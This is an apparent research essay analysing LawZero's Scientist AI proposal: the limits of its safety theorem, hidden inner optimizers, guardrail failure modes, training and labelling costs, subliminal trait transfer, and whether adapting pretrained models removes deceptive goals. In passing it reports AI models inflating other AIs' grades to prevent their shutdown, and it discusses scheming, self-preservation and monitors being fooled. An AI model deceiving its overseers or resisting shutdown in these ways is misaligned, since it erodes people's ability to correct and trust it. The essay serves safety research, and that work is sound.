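The theorem also depends on contextualization, for which the paper gives no finished algorithm. The paper says to expect occasional labelling errors, and proposes handling them with quality checks and more cautious answers. If the labelling program made the same mistake throughout a subject, the problem would be more serious, because thousands of wrong answers could share a cause.

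The rarity premise can fail when errors have a common cause. In the toy case, R_shell is 10⁻⁴⁰ only if networks containing something that makes all 40 errors together are at least that rare. In his talk, Bengio illustrates rarity with Go. If about 1 move in 100 is good enough and a player has to find 100 of them, a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He takes the logarithm of this number as a measure of how much agency winning requires. By the same calculation, a thousand wins in a row would have probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a program that plays Go well can win all thousand games, and it need not be longer than a program that wins one. The probability that a random network wins every game is therefore at least the share of networks that contain such a program, however many games there are. Similarly, a harmful plan with more steps is not necessarily rarer among networks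 that can plan.

This matters most for what AI safety researchers call an inner optimizer, a process inside a trained network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. One argument for expecting one is that a general planner may be an efficient way to predict many different things. A Predictor has to explain what people and AI agents do, so it probably needs something like a planner anyway. Adding a hidden goal might then take only a few more binary choices. If it took 20 particular choices, about one in a million such networks would have the goal. For the probability to be as low as 10⁻²⁸, it would have to take about 93. Nobody knows how many it would take in a real network.

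Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors makes no difference. An inner optimizer can do serious harm only through a coordinated set of wrong answers to the guardrail's questions, and they argue that such sets are extremely rare among Predictors with the same loss. Training also gives no reward for achieving a hidden goal in the world. If the optimizer's reasoning appears in the Explainer's statements, people can read it. If the Explainer instead gives a false justification, the Predictor must assign consistent probabilities to every step, and training penalises inconsistencies.

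They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it internally knows. A network could hold beliefs that never appear in words. Bengio also said in his talk that he could not completely rule out that the meaning of the unobserved statements would gradually drift, and he proposed tests for this.

The reply is convincing about reward, because training on past records would not strengthen a hidden goal for succeeding in the world. It is less convincing about rarity. Forty wrong answers among billions barely change the average loss, so a network that was honest about everything else could have a loss in the same band as a fully honest one. The claim that such networks are rare comes from counting possible patterns of answers. But random initialization draws weights, and one mechanism in the weights can produce a whole pattern.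 The authors recognise a related weakness in their estimate, which could fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes and many networks are found.

A guardrail can also fail without any coordination. Suppose an untrained network puts the chance of harm at 50% for every question. The log-odds comparison then gives no difference between releasing and withholding, so the guardrail approves everything at any threshold above zero. This is harmless if the system releases only the network's own worthless forecasts. But if the network is guarding another company's agent, it will approve every harmful action the agent proposes. Most random networks give answers close to 50%, so in the highest-loss bands nearly all of them could be dangerous as guardrails for another agent, and R_shell would be close to 1.

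Developers could avoid this by having the guardrail refuse any action with more than, say, a 1% estimated chance of harm, because the untrained network would then block everything. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that starting near 50% helps if a dangerous error requires an estimate below some small threshold. The protection therefore depends on the guardrail's rule as well as the random weights.

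### Whether a weaker bound could cover adapted models

The paper contains a simpler result that does not depend on the starting weights. If continued training brings the Predictor arbitrarily close to the posterior, the guarded system becomes as safe as it would be with the ideal Predictor. With enough adaptation, the original weights should stop mattering, which fits Bengio's optimism about adapting pretrained models. But the result doesn't establish how much adaptation is enough, and it assumes that the Predictor comes to understand factual statements as intended. Doubt about that assumption is the paper's stated reason for excluding pretrained models.

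One could also keep the main theorem and measure R_shell for pretrained models instead of arguing that it is tiny. If testers examined 300 independently pretrained models and found no dangerous ones, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such models are dangerous, but 1% is far higher than 10⁻²⁸. Each model would need its own pretraining run, since noisy copies of one model share its history, and the testers would have to recognise a dangerous model even if it behaved well during tests. A low rate across all the models also would not show that the rate in the worst band is low. Because C_bad is never below 1, a bound of this form could not show that adaptation had removed a danger already present at the start.

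A more promising approach would be to prove that no dangerous Predictor can have a loss below some level. Any network that got below it would then be safe, whatever its history. The paper already requires training to give a minimum share of its weight to questions about harm, which would help with such a proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this share is 1%, that there are a million equally weighted questions about harm, and that a dangerous Predictor gets at least 40 of them wrong, at a cost of 4 units of loss each. Its total loss is then at least

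0.01 × (40 / 1,000,000) × 4 = 0.0000016.

A general-purpose Predictor would have to score within about two millionths of perfect, and developers could not confirm that it had, because they cannot compute the posterior exactly. A guardrail with a narrow job could meet the requirement much more easily. If it were trained only on 1,000 questions about harm, the same 40 errors would put its score at least 0.16 away from perfect, a gap 100,000 times as large. Developers would still need reliable estimates of the correct answers to those questions, but they might be able to get them if the subject were narrow enough.

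## What a full run from scratch takes

A team that starts from random weights has to pay for training that a downloaded model has already had. Bengio estimates that a full-scale run costs billions of dollars. Smaller runs cost far less, but training a Scientist AI also involves expenses that training an ordinary language model does not.

### Four training runs

Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a simple rule:

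training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *T* is the number of training tokens, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Processing a token takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. In networks that use only some of their weights on each token, *N* counts only the weights used per token.

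The dollar figures below assume that a GPU such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that the team gets 40% of that in practice, and that each GPU rents for US$2.50 an hour. One GPU hour then provides 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the rent doubles, so do the dollar figures.

| Run | FLOP | GPU hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion weights from scratch, 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,300 | US$21,000 |
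| Adapting 70 billion weights, 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²² | 15,000 | US$36,000 |
| 70 billion weights from scratch, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | US$11 million |
| A frontier run the size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | US$870 million |

The last row uses a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, for xAI's model Grok 4.

The first two runs cost about the same, and a university department could pay for either. The 10-billion run keeps the theorem's starting condition but produces a weak model. The adapted model keeps most of the ability that somebody else trained into it with about 300 times as much computing, but the theorem no longer applies to it. A team that wants both the theorem and a capable model needs the run in the third row, which costs 500 times as much as the first. A frontier run costs 80 times as much as the third.

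### Costs that an ordinary language model does not have

Before training, the team has to contextualize the corpus. Suppose a language model with 8 billion weights reads all 15 trillion tokens and writes a relabelled version of the same length. It performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, so the job takes

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is just under 8% of the 70-billion run, or about US$830,000.

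The actual cost would probably be higher, because GPUs usually work less efficiently when a model is writing than when it is training. If they ran at 10% of their maximum speed while the model was writing, the cost would rise to US$2.1 million, or 19% of the run's cost. The size of the labelling model affects the cost even more. A labeller with 70 billion weights would need two-thirds as much computing as the training run itself.

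A short program could do some of this work, such as attaching a website's name and a date to each page. But Bengio and colleagues also require every record to be a statement that is either true or false. "Hello!" has to become a statement that Yoshua said hello, and "Red is the best color" a statement about what somebody said or prefers. The Explainer must also consider whether each reported claim is true, so the labeller has to pick the claims out of the text. When a newspaper quotes a minister who is summarising a study, a small model may attribute a claim to the wrong source. The team would pay for the labelling only once, though, because every later run could use the same corpus.

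Training on unobserved statements could take much more compute, because the Predictor has to score several of them for every record. Suppose a record has 200 tokens and the Explainer generates five statements of 40 tokens each. In the arrangement that uses the least compute, the Predictor processes the record and all five statements in one pass, so it trains on 400 tokens instead of 200. If the Explainer is as large as the Predictor, reading the record and writing the statements adds two-thirds of the compute needed to train a language model on the record alone. The total is then 2.7 times the compute for that ordinary training, not counting the compute to train the Explainer.

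A more expensive arrangement would score each statement together with the record in its own pass, then make a final pass over everything. The Predictor would process 1,600 tokens, at a total of 8.7 times the ordinary cost. The 70-billion run would therefore need between US$29 million and US$95 million of computing instead of US$11 million. Bengio and colleagues also allow the Explainer to sample several sets of statements for one query, which would multiply the cost again if done throughout training.

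The same factor applies to adaptation, but the total remains affordable. At 8.7 times the ordinary cost, adapting the 70-billion-parameter model would take about US$320,000 of computing. An equally inefficient training method could be ruinous for a team that starts from scratch.

The Predictor might also learn less from each token. A language model predicts every token, so a 200-token passage gives it 200 chances to improve, while a Predictor that only judges whether a whole statement is true gets one. Bengio and colleagues describe a way to recover next-token prediction by asking the Predictor for the probability that a statement continues with a particular token. If LawZero trained on questions like these, the Predictor could learn as much from each passage as a language model does. The paper presents this as possible in principle and does not measure how efficiently a Predictor would learn.

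### Will the cost be similar?

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect the cost to be "really significantly different" from that of an ordinary model. Because the architecture and optimisation method would stay the same, LawZero could use other developers' improvements. The formal paper similarly says that the same architectures, data and computing should be enough to retain a language model's predictive ability, but it calls this an engineering requirement that it does not verify.

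His expectation is reasonable for the hardware and software but harder to defend for the amount of computing. It could still hold if a few short statements per record were enough, or if learning to explain the data let the Predictor reach the same ability with fewer records. Leaving out reinforcement learning would also save computing. If a developer uses half its computing for reinforcement learning, a Scientist AI could use twice as much for pretraining without exceeding that developer's total, but not 8.7 times as much. LawZero could measure the actual multiple in its small trial runs, long before paying for a large one.

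A company that wants an agent and an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor it would have to pay for two models. Wiblin suggested that this would double the computing cost, and Bengio said that was roughly right. He pointed out that companies already have to choose between a small, cheap monitor that a cleverer agent might fool and a full-sized language model that costs as much as the agent and may not be honest.

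### Trial runs and staff

The price of one successful run excludes the experiments and failed runs that come before it. A team using a new training objective would have to find out which settings work at several sizes. Suppose it made fifty runs at the 10-billion size and three runs each costing a tenth as much as the 70-billion run, then abandoned its first full attempt halfway through. At ordinary training costs, this would add about US$10 million, nearly doubling the computing bill. Scoring unobserved statements would add to the cost of the trials too.

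Salaries are also a large part of the budget at this scale. Employing sixty people for two years, at US$250,000 a year each including overheads, would cost US$30 million. That is almost three times the computing cost of an ordinary 70-billion-parameter run, although in a frontier run computing would cost far more than staff.

| 70-billion Scientist AI from scratch | Low estimate | High estimate |
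|---|---|---|
| Final training run | US$29 million | US$95 million |
| Labelling the corpus | US$2 million | US$2 million |
| Trial runs | US$26 million | US$85 million |
| Staff for two years | US$30 million | US$30 million |
| Total | US$87 million | US$212 million |

These are rough estimates that depend on the assumptions above, especially the number of unobserved statements and how the Predictor scores them. Applying the same two factors to a run the size of Grok 4 gives US$2.3 billion to US$7.5 billion for the final run alone, which is consistent with Bengio's estimate of billions.

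### What LawZero can afford

In the April 2026 interview, Bengio said that LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported an initial US$30 million from donors, followed by a major grant from the Gates Foundation. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero had $40 million at launch, which is close to The Logic's initial figure if the amount is in Canadian dollars. With US$35 million, LawZero could have paid for the computing in an ordinary 70-billion-parameter run, but not for a whole project like the one in the table.

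Bengio also said in April that he was negotiating with governments and expected to have hundreds of millions soon. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) reports that the two countries had already named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation in a February declaration. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that they would provide up to C$300 million. The news site BetaKit reported that LawZero had secured the full amount, but the announcement gives it only as a maximum. The money is meant to pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

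C$300 million is about US$216 million at an exchange rate of US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar. If LawZero received all of it and spent half on computing, it could buy about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the rental price assumed above. That would be enough for ten ordinary training runs of a 70-billion-parameter model, and is an eighth of the computing used to train Grok 4. The full US$216 million would cover the low cost estimate for a 70-billion-parameter Scientist AI twice, but would only just cover the high one.

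LawZero could therefore probably afford a serious test of the from-scratch route without waiting for a company or government to spend billions. The resulting model would be comparable in size and training data to good open models from 2024, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B. It would be much more informative than a 10-billion-parameter model, though still far behind the leading systems of late 2026. Bengio acknowledged in April that even hundreds of millions would be "peanuts" next to what the leading companies have, but he thought it would be enough for a proof of concept, which might persuade companies to pay for larger runs.

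A dedicated cluster also limits a run to what it can finish in a reasonable time. With 4,000 GPUs like the one above, LawZero would need about six weeks for an ordinary 70-billion-parameter run and between four and thirteen months for the Scientist AI version. A run the size of Grok 4 would take almost ten years, even without the extra statements. Nvidia's donation of computing could shorten these times. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so those products are more likely to come from adaptation or small models than from a large run that has not yet begun.

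### Does the labelling model contaminate the run?

If a pretrained language model labels the corpus, it influences the Predictor even though the Predictor starts from random weights. In the interview, Bengio endorsed a plan in which existing models would label who said what and also produce a set of verified facts, with some human oversight. The first set might include only things that 99.9% of people would agree on.

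Producing the verified facts is the riskier job. The formal paper reserves factual syntax for measurements, program outputs and proofs, whereas agreement among 99.9% of people is only evidence about what people believe. If nearly everyone shared a mistaken belief, the labeller could enter it into the training data as a fact. That would build in some of the widely shared biases that Bengio hopes Scientist AI will correct. Following the paper's rule would avoid this.

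Bengio is confident that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. This is plausible if the errors are scattered at random, because the rest of the data would contradict them. But random checks could easily miss concentrated errors. 15 trillion tokens make 75 billion records of 200 tokens each. If people checked 10,000 records at random and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.03%, which would still allow more than 22 million wrong records.

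Now suppose the labeller mishandled 100,000 records about people shutting down AI systems. These would be only one record in 750,000, so the random check would have about a 1% chance of including even one. This subject is a concern because models in the peer-preservation experiments inflated the grades of other AIs to protect them from shutdown. A labeller with the same tendency might mark an AI's excuse as a fact, or leave out who made it. Checkers would do better to search for records on sensitive subjects and compare labels from models made by different companies. Even then, the models might share a bias learned from similar text.

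The safety theorem does not protect against this kind of error, because it measures danger by the honest posterior, *P*ₙ, which depends on the labelled data. If the labels hide a danger, a Predictor that misses it could count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues therefore list a neutral dataset and prior as a separate condition of their safety argument. They think that selecting data that steers the Predictor towards harm would be hard to do deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident. But they leave such deliberate attacks out of their analysis, and they do not rule out attacks on the labelling program itself.

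Starting from random weights therefore keeps the Predictor from inheriting a pretrained model's goals through its weights, but such goals could still reach it through the records the labeller writes. This route is narrower, because the labeller can't affect the Predictor in any other way. People can read at least a sample of those records, whereas they can't read goals directly from a network's weights.

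### Subliminal learning

Reading the records would not be enough if a model could pass on its traits through text that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this can happen, and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with an animal, and had it generate sequences of numbers unrelated to that trait. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers picked up the trait. If a labeller could pass on a tendency to protect itself in the same way, removing every suspicious sentence from its output would not help.

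The effect depended on shared starting weights. When the teacher and student came from different base models, the trait generally did not pass between them. Cloud and colleagues also showed mathematically that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot make its answers to other questions less like the teacher's. The hidden signal seems to depend on how a particular network stores information, so training on the same numbers would not pass the trait to a network with unrelated weights.

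A later University of Chicago study, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), casts doubt on how widely the effect occurs. It concludes that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Transfer was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt, as students fine-tuned with the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant" did not show the trait when the researchers later left that instruction out.

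Other researchers still treat hidden transfer as a safety problem. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits form clusters, and that a teacher's outputs also carry a signal for traits similar to its own. The student picked up what similar traits had in common early in training, and the effects became more distinct later. A team that tested a student only for the teacher's known trait might therefore miss a related one.

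This evidence is fairly reassuring for a Predictor trained from scratch. The Predictor would share no starting weights with the labeller, and training would change all its weights. In the number experiments, the teacher wrote all the training data, whereas most of the words in a contextualized corpus would still come from human authors. However, the experiments used tiny datasets compared with 15 trillion tokens, and nobody has tested whether a weak effect could build up over a full pretraining run.

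Adaptation is more exposed to traits transferring from the model that labels the data. A team might download an open model, label the data with a sibling of that model, and train with LoRA to save money. Researchers have seen traits transfer under these conditions. The team could avoid most of this risk by choosing a labeller from an unrelated model family and training all the weights, although the adapted model would still have whatever tendencies it started with.

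Both routes would benefit from having the labeller write as little as possible. If a program copied the original text and the labeller supplied only the speaker, the date and the boundaries of each claim, there would be less room for hidden signals and less text for people to check. Labelling would also take less compute. If the labeller's output were a tenth as long as the original text, labelling the corpus with the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 4.8 × 10²³.

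The Explainer could also introduce text from a pretrained model. Bengio and colleagues exclude a pretrained start only for the Predictor, and a randomly initialised Explainer could not propose a meaningful sentence until it had learned to write. Starting the Explainer from a language model would save time, but the Predictor would then train on statements chosen by a pretrained model. Even if the Predictor judged every statement neutrally, it could not learn from an explanation that the Explainer never proposed. The requirement to consider whether each reported claim is true limits this problem but does not cover motives or causes that nobody in the text has mentioned.

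## Adapting a pretrained model

A team that cannot afford to train from scratch can continue training a pretrained model on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio suggested starting from a base model, which has not been through reinforcement learning.

The team then contextualizes a body of text. The network has usually read much of that text already in raw form, so it mainly has to learn what the new labels mean. Bengio and colleagues want factual syntax to get its meaning from the pattern of evidence in the data, not from the wording alone. A team adapting a model could help by marking factual statements with a symbol that never appeared in pretraining. The network would already associate a phrase such as "it is a fact that" with the ways people have used it, including to win arguments.

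Wiblin suggested in the interview that current language models already represent what is true, because this helps them predict text, but then distort it in what they write. Bengio agreed completely. If they are right, adaptation mainly has to teach a model to report what it already represents, rather than teach it new facts.

Bengio said that the model would learn by predicting past events from earlier data, rather than through reinforcement learning, which Wiblin had assumed would be needed. This is harder with a downloaded model, because its pretraining data often includes the outcomes. A model pretrained on text up to 2025 can appear to forecast the winner of the 2022 World Cup when it has memorized the result. The team would need records from after the model's pretraining ended, or it would have to accept that some apparent predictions are memorized.

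The team periodically saves a copy of the model and measures its honesty and ability. Bengio and colleagues let developers choose between these copies only by measures computed from the fixed training data. A team that kept whichever copy scored best on a deception test would be selecting for models that look honest to testers, even if the test took place in a simulated company rather than a real deployment. It would be safer to decide in advance how long to train and to use the tests only to evaluate the result. Bengio similarly said that some of the theory's requirements, such as avoiding reinforcement learning, have so little downside that developers might as well follow them even without the guarantee.

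### Training a model to sample explanations

An Explainer should propose many explanations for a record, each roughly as often as it is likely to be true. Language models don't do this by default, because they write from left to right and cannot easily account for what comes later. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) found a way to train them to do it. Bengio co-wrote the paper, and the formal paper on Scientist AI cites it when describing the Explainer.

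In one of their examples, a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." The model has to supply the middle, such as "She ate a mouse." If *X* is the beginning, *Z* the middle and *Y* the end, the posterior probability of a middle is

*p*(*Z* | *X*, *Y*) = *p*(*XZY*) / Σ *p*(*XZ′Y*), summed over every possible middle *Z′*.

The top of the fraction is easy to compute. It is the probability that the language model gives to the three sentences in a row. The bottom is impossible to compute because there are far too many possible middles, so the method trains a sampler *q* instead. If *q* produces every middle in proportion to its posterior probability, then *p*(*XZY*) / *q*(*Z*) is the same for all of them. Training therefore adjusts *q* until these ratios agree.

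Imagine that only three middles are possible, and that the complete stories have probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. A sampler that picks them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time has ratios of 0.0075, 0.02 and 0.02. The most popular middle has the lowest ratio, so training makes it less common. The ratios all reach 0.01 when the sampler picks the middles 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, which are the correct posterior probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same numbers as rewards would push the model towards picking the first middle every time. (The actual loss also compares unfinished sentences, so the network gets more feedback from each sample.)

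Hu and colleagues tried this on models with up to 6 billion weights. In one experiment, the model had to add and subtract with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time. They trained it on 50 worked examples and 1,000 problems with answers but no working, all with three or four numbers. The table gives the percentage of new problems it got right.

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
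|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Posterior sampling | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The reinforcement learning model found strings of symbols that earned high rewards but did not use the calculator correctly. Posterior sampling did much better, including on problems longer than any in training. Its advantage shrank with more labelled data. In classifying sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective, it scored 71.4% with 10 labelled examples, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, it scored 87.7%, compared with 89.7% for supervised fine-tuning.

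Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves a model's inference but not its knowledge, so it does not fix miscalibration. This is a serious limitation for Scientist AI. In their experiments, the reward was the language model's own probability for the text, so an explanation that people often write would earn a high reward even if it was false. The method could produce a useful Explainer if a separately trained Predictor evaluated the proposals, but it could not by itself turn a language model into an honest Predictor.

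The paper describes the method as a kind of reinforcement learning, which Bengio says Scientist AI does not need. But consequence invariance allows a reward computed from the probabilities of fixed text, because that reward does not depend on what the model's outputs cause. The same algorithm would violate consequence invariance if its reward came from users' approval or from completing a task on a live website.

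Later researchers used the algorithm in that more conventional way. *FlowRL* (2025) applied it to long chains of reasoning to keep a model's solutions diverse, and used a small extra network to estimate the sum that nobody can compute. In *GFlowRL* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues found that this network did more harm than good. Training became severely unstable in 55 of 421 steps, and replacing the network's output with random numbers raised average accuracy from 35.6% to 36.2%. They instead estimated the sum by averaging over the answers the model had already generated for each problem. This worked on mathematics problems with a model of 235 billion total weights, on which FlowRL failed to converge. It also raised a 14-billion-weight model's competitive programming rating to 2048, 144 points above FlowRL's.

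These results show that the optimisation method can work at a scale useful to LawZero. They provide little evidence about honesty, because the rewards were for correct answers and passing software tests. Most statements that an Explainer proposes, such as claims about a writer's motive, can't be checked this way.

### What a pretrained start is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the value of pretraining in units of data. They took models pretrained on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and calculated how much extra Python a model of the same size would need to do equally well from scratch. When the new data were scarce, this "effective data transferred" followed a simple formula:

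*D*_T = *k* × *D*_F^α × *N*^β

Here *D*_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and *N* is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. For English to Python, *k* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. With 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python,

*D*_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 140 million characters.

Pretraining was therefore worth about 470 times as much Python as the model trained on. (Hernandez and colleagues give roughly 1,000 times for this case, which they read from a graph, so the formula is only approximate.)

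The advantage shrinks as the new dataset grows, because α is less than 1. The table shows the results of the same formula for a model with 70 billion weights, assuming four characters per token.

| New training text | Effective data, as a multiple of the new text |
|---|---|
| 25 million tokens | 70 |
| 250 million tokens | 11 |
| 2.5 billion tokens | 2.6 |
| 50 billion tokens | 1.1 |

The last row, which matches the size of the adaptation run priced earlier, almost certainly underestimates the benefit of a pretrained start. It makes that benefit equivalent to only 14% more data, so small that LawZero might as well begin with random weights. But the largest models in the experiments were tens of times smaller than the model in this run, and the formula stopped fitting well once data were plentiful. The formula also measures only how well a model predicts the new text. A Predictor has to answer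 questions about many subjects that 50 billion tokens would barely mention, and it could learn about them from the original 15 trillion.

Contextualized English is also much closer to ordinary English than Python is. When half the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, *k* rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. The same 300,000 characters of Python would then be worth about 1,800 times as much, almost four times the benefit of pretraining on English alone. LawZero could measure the constants for contextualized text before preparing much of it. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a small experiment of this kind, fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of the available data to see how quickly the results improve.

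*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula. The loss after *p* tokens of pretraining and *f* of fine-tuning is

*L* = (*G* + *A* × *p*^−α) × *f*^−β + *E*,

where the constants are fitted afresh and *E* is the loss that no amount of training removes. More pretraining shrinks the term with *A* but leaves *G*, which should be large when the two kinds of text have little in common. With unlimited pretraining, each token of new data would be worth (1 + *A*/*G*)^(1/β) tokens to a model trained from scratch. If β were 0.3, this would be about 2,000 when *A* is nine times *G*, but only 10 when they are equal.

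For Scientist AI, *G* could be small for knowledge of the world and larger for the distinction between what people say and what is true. A pretrained model might then appear to adapt quickly, because its predictions improve on most of the text, while it learns this distinction, the one thing LawZero wants to teach it, much more slowly.

### When the old weights get in the way

Pretraining can also make a model worse at learning. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest models, with about a million weights, did better trained from scratch than pretrained once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The pretrained versions never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of that size could use well. They called this ossification, and did not rule out that better settings would have fixed it or that larger models would behave differently.

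The ossified models stopped improving before training had erased the effect of their starting weights, so even extensive adaptation may not make the starting weights irrelevant.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied the problem in more than 450 runs, most closely with a model of 100 million weights that they pretrained on web text and then trained on code or mathematics. They found that the loss followed

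*L* = *A* × *D*₁^−α₁ × *D*₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log *D*₁) + *E*,

where *D*₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and *D*₂ the number in the second. A longer first stage gives the model a better start, but it also makes each further token less useful. Liew and Kato tested a formula of the kind in the 2024 study, in which the two stages don't interact in this way, and it fitted less well. Its typical error was about 40% larger for code and 90% larger for mathematics.

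The interaction can greatly change how much new data a model needs. As an invented example, suppose that the second-stage exponent is 0.10 after a short pretraining run and 0.06 after a long one. To halve the part of the loss that training can still remove, the first model needs about 1,000 times as much new data, and the second about 100,000 times as much. This illustrates why a well-trained model may be slow to unlearn what it learned first.

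There is some evidence of the same pattern in models that people use. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained several open models on newer text to update their knowledge. Models with more pretraining tokens per weight generally improved less. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, and the comparison could not separate the effect of long training from the effect of having few weights. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) put models through repeated cycles of further pretraining. All of them became worse at learning, but this took much longer for the largest model, with 314 million weights, than for the smallest, with 5 million.

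Both results favour adapting a large model over a small one trained on the same text. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens has seen about 1,900 tokens per weight, whereas one with 70 billion weights trained on the same text has seen about 210. Adapting the larger model costs more, but still little compared with a new training run.

Longer pretraining may also make models easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different stages of pretraining. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion copy before fine-tuning but up to 3% worse after it. To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained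 for longer, and fine-tuning had a similar effect. They found no overall loss in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so larger models may tolerate longer pretraining.

### Does adaptation remove inherited goals or cover them?

If a model's pretrained weights carry goals, small changes to the weights preserve its abilities but may leave the goals in place. Larger changes are more likely to disturb the goals, but also to destroy useful knowledge. Springer and colleagues found this trade-off for ordinary skills. Limiting the changes to the weights reduced the damage to existing skills but also limited how well the model could adapt.

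Some training methods, such as LoRA, leave the original model's weights unchanged and train only added ones. Hu and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments, so anyone who deletes the added weights gets the original model back, including any goals it had. Training all the weights avoids this but may not remove the old behaviour.

The target of training can preserve the old model too. If GFlowRL's training succeeds completely, then, apart from a small correction for length, the new model produces an output *y* with probability proportional to

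*π*_ref(*y*) × exp(*βr*(*y*)),

where *π*_ref is the original model, *r* is the reward and *β* sets how strongly the reward counts. The original model's preferences never drop out of this formula. If it considers a self-serving explanation a million times as likely as an honest one, then the honest explanation needs an advantage of about 14 in *βr* just to draw level, since ln(1,000,000) is 13.8. In places where the reward doesn't distinguish between them, the original preference survives in full. A team could reduce this problem by using the Predictor's current probabilities as the reference, but those also begin as the pretrained model's.

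The sabotage experiment in which Anthropic changed the AI's name suggests that training can hide a behaviour by improving one character while leaving others much as they were. Adaptation might likewise improve what the network writes in factual syntax and leave the rest much the same. In the earlier example, the odds were 19 to 1 in favour of the helpful assistant over the schemer. If adaptation cut the schemer's odds by a factor of 1,000, the assistant would be favoured by 19,000 to 1. A prompt 20 times as likely in text about the schemer as in text about the assistant would only reduce this to 950 to 1. But four independent cues of that strength would multiply the schemer's odds by 160,000, making it about eight times as likely as the assistant.

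Scientist AI training has an advantage over ordinary safety training here because it is meant to change how the network treats all text, whereas safety training usually covers a limited range of conversations. Training on a record of a schemer's words would give the network practice in explaining the schemer, even in unusual contexts. This should change more of the network than teaching it to be polite in a chat. But the network could learn to add the right labels in its last few layers while most of its processing stayed the same, and the training loss would not show whether this had happened.

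Adaptation has to remove any influence of a schemer's goals on the Predictor's own answers, but it should not erase everything the network knows about scheming, because a Predictor has to understand schemers. One could look for this influence by asking many pairs of questions that differ only in what is at stake for the Predictor. For example, the Predictor might estimate the risk of a software change that would replace the Predictor itself, and then the risk of an identical change to an unrelated program. If its estimates were consistently higher for its own replacement, with no difference in the evidence, then something like self-preservation would have survived.

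Researchers could also try to bring the old behaviour back. They could train the adapted model briefly on ordinary raw text, do the same to a Scientist AI of equal size trained from scratch, and count how many steps each takes before it starts to deceive. If the adapted model needs 100 steps and the one trained from scratch needs 10,000, the adapted model's old tendencies were probably still present and easy to bring back. If both need about the same number, that would be much better evidence that adaptation had removed them than a low rate of deception alone. LawZero could run this comparison on the small models it already plans to train from scratch.

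### The deception curve

Bengio hopes to show that deception falls as adaptation gets longer, while ability holds steady. This result would be his main argument for paying for a full training run.

He blames overfitting for the benchmark points that open models lose after a little fine-tuning, and he is confident that his team can find a way around the problem. Another possible explanation is the fragility that Springer and colleagues found, where fine-tuning damages real abilities as well as memorised answers. If overfitting is the cause, the model was never as capable as it looked and adaptation may have removed nothing of value, whereas damage from fragility would be a real loss that could grow with more adaptation.

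New test questions could distinguish overfitting from a loss of ability. A model might score 80% on a public benchmark and 70% on new questions of the same difficulty. If adaptation lowers the public score to 71% and leaves the score on new questions at 70%, overfitting is the likely explanation. If the scores fall to 71% and 61%, the model has lost some ability.

LawZero would also need a control. It could train a second copy of the same base model on the same documents for the same number of tokens, but as raw text with the ordinary next-token objective. Any loss of ability that both copies share would come from further training in general. Likewise, if deception fell equally in both copies, the Scientist AI objective would not be responsible for the improvement.

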